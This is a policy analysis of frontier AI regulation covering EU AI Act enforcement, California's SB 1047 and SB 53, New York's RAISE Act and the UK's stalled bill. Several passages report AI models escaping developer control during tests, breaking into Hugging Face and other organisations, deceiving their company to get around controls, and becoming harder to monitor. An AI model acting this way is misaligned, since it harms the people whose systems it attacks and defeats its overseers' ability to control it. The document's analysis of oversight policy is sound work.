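The Council can usually adopt a law with the votes of 15 of the 27 countries, if those countries hold 65% of the EU's population. No single government can veto a law, whereas each effectively has a veto at a summit. Blocking a law takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the population. France, Germany and Italy hold about 47%, so they needed only one ally. Majority voting therefore didn't let the other countries override the three, but it probably made each of them more willing to bargain, since a country that held out alone would lose. In February 2024 all 27 governments endorsed the text.

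A simpler explanation is that the costs fell mainly on foreign companies. Most companies above the threshold were American, so European governments could regulate them without hurting many voters' employers. The resistance came from countries with promising developers of their own, which fits this explanation. Because all these conditions held at once for the AI Act, it is impossible to tell from this case alone which of them was necessary.

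### The code of practice

Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

A developer that signs the safety chapter writes a framework for managing four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk it defines tiers, usually according to what a model can do, and states in advance which level of risk it will accept. Before release it tests the model, applies safeguards, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and sends the AI Office a report. It must normally bring in independent evaluators as well. The developer must send a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure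 within two days, and on a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

The developer therefore chooses the level of risk against which it judges its own model. In November 2026, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The complaint is fair, but a written limit is still useful because the AI Office can ask a company why it released a model that exceeded the limit.

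OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code of practice. Mistral did so even though France had tried to shield companies like it from binding rules. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

Meta refused to sign at all, though it still had to comply with the Act. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. A voluntary code can't add to anyone's legal duties, but officials who have approved one way of complying will compare other methods with it, so Meta had some reason to worry that it would end up following much of the code anyway.

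### The Omnibus and the rules it delayed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing part of the AI Act, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments took effect in July 2026 and delay the duties on high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The original proposal tied the delay to the technical standards that companies would need in order to comply.

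The Omnibus didn't postpone the separate duties on general-purpose models. Before the package passed, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over model providers. An employer in Milan who screens applicants with a tool built on Claude therefore has no high-risk duties until December 2027, while Anthropic has had to assess the systemic risks of its newest models since August 2025.

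In 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted the law to govern applications and leave models to self-regulation. The outcome was close to the reverse, because by August 2026 the model rules were enforceable while many of the rules on applications did not yet apply. The Omnibus also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

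### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require safeguards and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, or have the company withdraw or recall it. It could fine a company with €40 billion in annual sales up to 3% of that amount, or €1.2 billion.

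The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with companies as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers held in reserve. By 11 September the Commission's tone was sharper. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

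The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about twenty others on copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

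It isn't entirely clear whether these first requests were legally binding. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says they were. But Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". The Mondaq article explains that under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer. If the same distinction applies to models, a company could have ignored these requests without breaking the law.

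OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three other organisations during tests, both told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

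OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies, and it had not fined either company.

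A formal case would depend on whether the Act covers what companies do before a model goes on the market, a question the 2023 compromise left open. The Act exempts research, testing and development at that stage, and lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the incidents therefore fall outside it. Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins could instead show that the companies had failed to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 supports that reading, because it requires providers to address systemic risks that come from a model's development as well as its use.

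The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory, where a regulator has little reason to intervene, but it is harder to defend when a test damages a stranger's computers. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as planned testing of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an escape. The companies' position would also be weaker for any model already on sale at the time of the test. If the Commission loses the argument, the EU's main law on frontier AI won't cover the best-documented cases of models escaping control until the companies release the models involved.

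The Commission also has few people for this work. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 people work on AI safety. The campaign group Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, urged the Commission to examine threats to fundamental rights too, and not to spend its enforcement resources solely on cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Office has 40 people, so it can't do much about one set of risks without neglecting the other.

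## California's vetoed safety bill and the law that followed

Three months after the EU adopted the AI Act, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. It would have required developers of the largest models to test them, prepare to shut them down and keep dangerous ones off the market. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and follow them.

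### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It would also have covered a new version of such a model if a company spent more than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning it. A start-up that adapted somebody else's model for $2 million would not have counted as its developer.

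The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition covered other harms of similar severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

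Before training began, a developer would have needed cybersecurity strong enough for the risks, a way to shut the model down, and a written safety protocol that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The state's attorney general could go to court and argue that the developer had judged wrongly, but this was not licensing, because no official had to approve the release.

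News outlets such as Michigan Public (2024) called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch". A shutdown would have covered a model's training and every copy the developer controlled. It would not have covered copies of an open model that other people had already downloaded, so the requirement would not by itself have prevented open release. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut off their access.

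The bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to the public, the attorney general could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the compute thresholds.

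### The vote and the lobbying

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Without a federal law, the bill would in practice have set the national standard. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense campaign by the technology industry to defeat it.

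OpenAI, Google and Meta were among the opponents. OpenAI argued that the federal government should write such rules. A year earlier Altman had suggested to senators that developers might need a licence, which SB 1047 did not require. Anthropic asked for changes, and after Wiener made several of them, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill.

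Some of the most prominent opponents were Democrats in Congress. Eight House members from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who both represent parts of Silicon Valley, asked Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it well-intentioned but ill-informed. Lofgren objected that it focused on hypothetical dangers and largely ignored existing ones such as misinformation and discrimination, much as Kamala Harris had argued at the time of the Bletchley summit. Wiener and Newsom are also Democrats, so party conflict can't explain the dispute.

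### Newsom's veto message

In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the case for the bill. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", that developers needed safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He also thought California might be right to act alone if Congress didn't. He therefore agreed with Wiener that the risk was real, that action was urgent and that the state could take it, but he objected to this particular bill.

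Newsom's main objection was that the bill used a model's size and cost to decide whether to cover it. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones covered, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". The premise is reasonable, since a small model trained on biological data could be more useful to a terrorist than a large chatbot. But it is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left the large ones uncovered too. The bill let a state agency change the compute thresholds every year but not lower the $100 million cost test, so a cheap but dangerous model would have stayed outside the law.

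Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of where the model was used. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument against the EU's rules for AI models. But a developer has to test and protect a model before knowing whether a customer will ask it to summarise emails or to help with a pathogen.

Newsom's request for better evidence was more persuasive. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do, and he pointed out that the US AI Safety Institute was still writing its guidance. SB 1047 would have required "reasonable care", but nobody had settled which tests a careful developer should run. A company could have tested a model in good faith and learned only in court that it should have done more.

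Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, answered the veto message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He summed up most of the bill's duties as having a safety policy, telling the state what it was and following it. That describes the safety protocol but understates the bill as a whole, which would have barred even a developer with an excellent policy from releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. Wiener called the veto a setback and said it left the companies without binding restrictions from American policymakers, according to The Verge's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill*.

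### The expert report and the new bill

After the veto, Newsom asked for a better approach from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025.

The group didn't endorse any bill, but it argued that evidence for policy should include simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, as well as observed harms. This broader standard gave Newsom the evidence he had asked for without making the state wait for an accident. One of the group's historical examples was the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about cancer. Since AI companies also know more about their products than anyone else, the group recommended "trust but verify". Developers would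 publish information about their models and report harmful incidents, outsiders would check the published information, and the law would protect employees who reported dangers.

Wiener already had a bill, SB 53, in progress. It at first covered whistleblowers and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, and the Senate had passed it 37 to 0 in May. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that in July, the month after the final report, he added requirements to publish safety protocols and report on risks.

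The Assembly then strengthened the bill before weakening it. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed yearly independent audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would start in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. According to the committee's September analysis, later changes made to meet opponents' concerns removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, took away the attorney general's power to adjust who was covered, and ended the protection for contractors who report dangers.

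The table compares the vetoed bill with the law Newsom signed, using the text of SB 53 in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models and developers | Above 10^26 operations and $100M in training cost | Above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500M in annual revenue |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or $500M in damage from certain causes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1B in damage, in one incident |
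| Safety plan | In place before training; published with redactions | Published with redactions; the developer must follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed; large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None; developers describe how they use outside assessors |
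| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, for harmful violations; also damages | $1M per violation |
| Sellers of computing power | Must identify large customers | No duties |
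| Changes to the threshold | By a state agency, with the new board's approval | By the legislature, on a state department's advice |

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. SB 1047's audits and annual statements would have given officials more to check, but SB 53 is more explicit about models that have not gone on sale. That matters because a model can escape its developer's control before any customer has used it.

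### Why Newsom signed the second bill

Newsom had objected to SB 1047's threshold because it was based on size and cost, but he then signed SB 53, which kept the same compute threshold and replaced the $100 million training cost with a test of the developer's revenue. A company with $400 million in revenue and a huge model would be exempt from its main duties. SB 53 is also slower to adapt, since a department can only advise the legislature on new definitions. Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 therefore don't explain his change of mind very well.

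SB 53's lighter duties better explain why Newsom signed it after vetoing the earlier bill. A threshold that leaves out a dangerous model or includes a harmless one does less harm when the law requires a published report than when it bans release. The California Governor's Office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), stressed both "commonsense guardrails" and continued innovation.

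Anthropic moved from cautious approval of SB 1047 to full support for SB 53. In a letter reproduced in the committee's September analysis, the company praised the new bill for avoiding "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It said the requirements would formalize what it and several competitors already did, and would stop companies from cutting back on safety to keep up with each other. This is a good argument for writing existing practice into law, but it also suggests that the law wouldn't require a company like Anthropic to change much.

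Much of the industry still objected. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. The last three complained that the revenue test left out small developers of powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. Any test based on a developer's size has this problem, as Bommasani and colleagues had warned. But the committee had added the revenue test to spare start-ups, and these trade groups would probably have objected to strict rules for start-ups as well.

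The lighter bill got about as much support in the Senate as SB 1047 had. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records a final vote of 29 to 8, compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047. The Senate had passed an earlier text unanimously in May, but eight senators voted no once the bill contained real duties for developers. In the Assembly, support rose from 48 votes for SB 1047 to 59 for SB 53, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. Both bills had ample majorities, so Wiener's main challenge was writing a bill that Newsom would sign.

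### New York, Illinois and the auditors

Newsom offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York was already close to enacting a similar law. Its legislature had approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and the California committee compared the two bills before voting on SB 53. Both required a published safety framework, incident reports and whistleblower protections. New York's bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California's, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

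Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The revised act kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and, according to her office, set maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In both states, the governor accepted rules for frontier developers only after their sponsors had reduced the penalties for breaking them.

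Audits have been harder to agree on. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills with annual outside audits. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than SB 53 by including such audits, which California gave up. An auditor can find that a company skipped a test promised in its published plan, which readers can't learn from the plan itself.

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI systems. Under AB 1405, auditors who check whether an AI system complies with state law must register from 2029, keep their records for ten years and avoid conflicts of interest. For example, they can't assign someone who was responsible for the same work at the audited company within the past year. SB 813 creates a higher, optional tier of state-approved auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying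 Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, although an audit may reduce a company's liability for harm.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, said that the state couldn't expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Under these laws, a frontier developer may still assess itself instead of hiring an auditor. But it makes some sense to create a register of auditors before making audits compulsory. The committee had delayed compulsory audits to 2030 because there were too few auditors, and a register with standards could help to increase their number. The promise of lower liability is riskier, because a company looking for legal protection has a reason to choose the most lenient auditor it can find.

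Nine days after signing the two laws, and two months after the Hugging Face attack, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year and set up an expert group to recommend stronger safety laws. The order also raised the possibility of placing approved auditors inside frontier companies, and of a "kill switch" that the government could verify, which would be a stricter form of the shutdown requirement Newsom had vetoed two years before. At the end of September he said, "We have to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership", and did not rule out a special session of the legislature (CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*).

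### Whether the states are converging

IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* suggested in 2025 that the law could be the first of several focused on transparency, since broader state AI laws had met heavy resistance from business. New York's law supports that prediction. Both states now require published safety plans and incident reports, and a developer can probably meet much of both laws with the same documents. The two laws set different deadlines for incident reports and different maximum fines, and only Illinois's bill would require yearly audits.

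The three states are also unusual. All have Democratic governors and legislatures, and California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, by Newsom's count. Other states have mostly regulated particular uses of AI. Bommasani and colleagues mention a Utah law that requires some chatbots to identify themselves as AI, and a Colorado law meant to prevent discrimination in automated decisions. Legislatures may regulate these uses because their voters encounter them, while few states have a frontier developer whose safety plan they could inspect.

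Like the sponsor of the Idaho bill on pretrial software, Wiener gave up a stricter rule and settled for transparency. He won over the governor but not most of his opponents.

### Whether the laws are too weak

Shayna Korol asked in Vox in September 2025 whether SB 53 would prevent major disasters. Several of the law's terms give reason for doubt. A large developer sets its own limits on risk, as under the EU's code of practice, and may change its safety framework if it publishes a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual sales for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, while the EU can fine a company up to 3%.

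The law also requires less reporting than its references to loss of control suggest. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the attack only if it met three conditions, each of which lawyers could dispute: the models deceived the company to get around its controls, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

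Earlier bill texts would have covered such an event more clearly. The definition in the July 2025 version of SB 53 included a loss of control that caused property damage. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Legislators narrowed the definition to answer the industry's objections before any such case at a company had become public.

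Supporters can reply that transparency makes stricter rules possible later, because officials who receive several years of incident reports will know more about which tests work and which companies ignore their own plans. But the reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual summaries, due from January 2027, will not name the companies. To learn whether a particular developer is careless, legislators will depend on the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general to share the full report, which the law allows but doesn't require.

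## The United Kingdom's promised frontier AI bill

Labour promised in its manifesto to regulate frontier AI developers, and in July 2024 it won a majority of more than 170 seats in the House of Commons. By early December 2026 it still hadn't introduced the bill. A British government with a secure Commons majority faces no equivalent of Newsom's power to veto a bill the legislature has passed, and by convention the House of Lords doesn't block a manifesto promise.

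### From the white paper to the missing bill

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government decided against a new AI law. Its white paper set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices, for example, and the data protection regulator with AI that handles personal information. This approach works for a product with an obvious regulator, but a frontier model has uses in every field, and no regulator supervised the company that trained it. In February 2024 the same government conceded that developers of the most capable systems would probably need binding rules eventually, but it set no date.

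Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for the session of Parliament, said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the law would come within the next year. It would make companies' voluntary agreements on testing binding and make the AI Safety Institute independent of ministers.

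In Munich on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. The same day, the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The new name was consistent with the speech, since Kyle was treating loss of control as a matter of national security. But the institute gained no legal powers, so a company could still refuse it access to a model.

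That month, newspapers reported that ministers had postponed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. By June 2025 Kyle was planning a larger bill for the next session, covering copyright as well as safety. That session opened in May 2026, but the bill has not appeared. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the next King's Speech isn't expected before late 2027.

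### A testing institute that depends on goodwill

Britain has more official expertise in frontier AI than most countries. The institute has over a hundred technical specialists, and its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

However, the institute isn't a regulator. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release or the disclosure of incidents. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees.

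Anthropic's decision not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, reported by Mondaq, showed how fragile the arrangement was. By mid-October the institute again had early access to major American models, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, although no British law had required the companies to grant it.

### The reasons ministers give

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at Labour's 2026 conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

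John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed work can infringe copyright but is unlikely to be a crime, and the usual consequence is a lawsuit from the owner. A company with enough money could buy licences or risk being sued. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training happened in Britain.

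The argument about data centres has the same weakness, because a country that cannot build a dangerous system can still be exposed to one. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without using British infrastructure, and they could have attacked a British company just as easily.

Two weeks later, Narayan (2026) made a better case in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them, and concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. He is right, but the inspectors had a law to enforce, while the AI Security Institute has the expertise but no frontier AI law to enforce.

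He also said that no single country could deal with these challenges alone, especially when companies distribute capable models openly. A British regulator couldn't recall an open model that people had already downloaded, and it would have trouble punishing a developer with no office or customers in Britain. But most of the companies the manifesto referred to do sell in Britain, and the EU regulates many of the same companies because they sell there.

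In the same speech Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, replied that the government's announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

### Washington, growth and copyright

Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, suspects another cause, a "Washington effect" in which American caution about regulation discourages other governments from acting. The newspaper reports of February 2025 also suggest this. But this is a law firm's suspicion, and American influence can't explain everything, since the Conservatives had also avoided legislation while Joe Biden was president.

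Growth policy probably mattered as well. In January 2025 the government accepted a plan of 50 recommendations to help Britain profit from AI. Davé notes that a year later it had met 38 of them, but only half of the recommendations on regulation, and that the plan never included stricter AI legislation. Officials could therefore report good progress on the plan without a frontier AI bill.

The copyright dispute gave ministers a more immediate reason to hesitate. In 2025 the Lords repeatedly amended a data bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used, and the Commons repeatedly removed the amendments. An AI safety bill would give peers another chance to add this requirement. Kyle decided to put safety and copyright in one bill. This tied a policy on catastrophic risk, which had support in several parties, to a dispute between musicians, publishers and technology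 companies that the government had only just got through.

Britain also depends on foreign models. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that British companies need quick access to the best American and Chinese systems, partly to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, compared with 11% in the EU. The gap gives ministers some reason to be cautious about legislating. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law can't explain the 7%. If the EU's stricter rules explain the whole difference, they affected about one release in 25.

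Ministers had the votes to pass a narrow bill in 2024 or 2025, but they seem to have decided that its benefit was less certain than its likely drawbacks, which were losing investment and American goodwill and using up parliamentary time.

### What 125 signatures show

Most of the organised pressure on ministers has come through ControlAI, the advocacy group that found, when briefing parliamentarians, that few of them knew much about AI. MLex's *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* describes the group's campaign as calling on the government to keep its promise of frontier AI legislation.

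In 2026, lgonza and a co-author posted the fullest assessment of the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum. It isn't independent of ControlAI. Both writers disclose that they belong to the Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI commented on the draft. Much of their data also comes from ControlAI.

They report that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met it went on to sign. This was quick for a campaign that had about three people working on Parliament and started with no contacts there.

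The signatories repeat the view of Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They accept that specialised AI is beneficial but say superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

The statement calls for a law and specifies which systems the law should cover, which makes it more than a general expression of concern. But it names no duty, regulator or penalty, so it isn't a concrete measure. It was especially easy for Labour MPs to sign, since they had stood for election on the same promise.

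lgonza and the co-author rate the request as a high level of commitment, in the same class as publicly backing particular legislation. That seems too generous. Of the campaigns they compare it with, the People's Pledge asked MPs to support a referendum on EU membership, and 87 agreed in about a year. An MP who signed that pledge had chosen a specific policy.

Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, also in their comparison, is a better guide to what signatures can achieve. From 2005 it asked MPs to support a climate change bill, and 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed a parliamentary motion. The government announced a bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008. ControlAI had the support of roughly 46 MPs, about 7% of the Commons. Signing a motion is an easier commitment, but 412 MPs are harder for a government to ignore than 46.

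The campaign also competes with the industry for ministers' attention. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, the technology department's ministers had at least 314 meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters and none with ControlAI, according to the assessment. As the assessment notes, such meetings aren't evidence of undue influence, and ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers.

### From signatures to bills

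In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government had introduced to protect essential services. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that was reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption of infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. The minister would also have had to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence.

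Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored the amendment, including John McDonnell, from Labour's left, and the Conservative Desmond Swayne, who agree on little else. Far more MPs had signed the statement, but the comparison is rough because an amendment's sponsors don't need to collect every supporter's name. The government later rejected the idea of an emergency "kill switch".

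Sobel then went further with the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would ban developing any system able to seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Offenders could face large fines or prison. The government would monitor and restrict the precursors of such systems and would have a duty to seek a worldwide ban.

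The definition depends on what a system could do to the state, so it is less likely than the Sanders–Casar definition to cover an ordinary chatbot. Nobody can safely build a system to find out whether it meets the definition, so in practice the rules on precursors would matter most. A regulator would have to decide how much computing power or autonomy makes today's research a precursor. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, its first main debate, for 13 November 2026. The bill had no government support, and backbenchers' bills rarely become law without it.

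Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, on which Swayne sits. The committee's September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, concentrated on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) say in *AI & Human Rights* that the report proposed an AI Act and a statutory body that could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. They object that a single regulator for every sector may not know enough about both hospitals and law firms.

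Within a year, Sobel had promoted an emergency power, a ban on superintelligence and a general AI regulator. The three could coexist, but each would need different experts and face different opponents. An MP who fears biased welfare software may see little use in a ban on systems that don't exist yet.

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed proposal for frontier AI. It identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the absence of a legal right to inspect models and of a duty to report incidents. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* says that, under the proposal, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator could pause dangerous training or block a release. Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat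 MPs sit on the committee, so a fairly strict measure can attract cross-party support among MPs who have spent months hearing evidence.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who would apply it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's statement | Ask for "binding regulation" of the most powerful systems | Not stated | 125 signatories by May |
| Emergency powers amendment | Allow shutdown of data centres or AI systems | A minister | Government rejected the idea |
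| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Ban superintelligence and restrict its precursors | Government and criminal courts | No government backing |
| Joint Committee's AI Act | Protect rights wherever organisations develop or use AI | One statutory body for all sectors | Government made no commitment |
| Business committee's AI Safety and Security Bill | Require checks and allow a regulator to halt training or release | A new regulator, separate from the institute | Published on 18 November |

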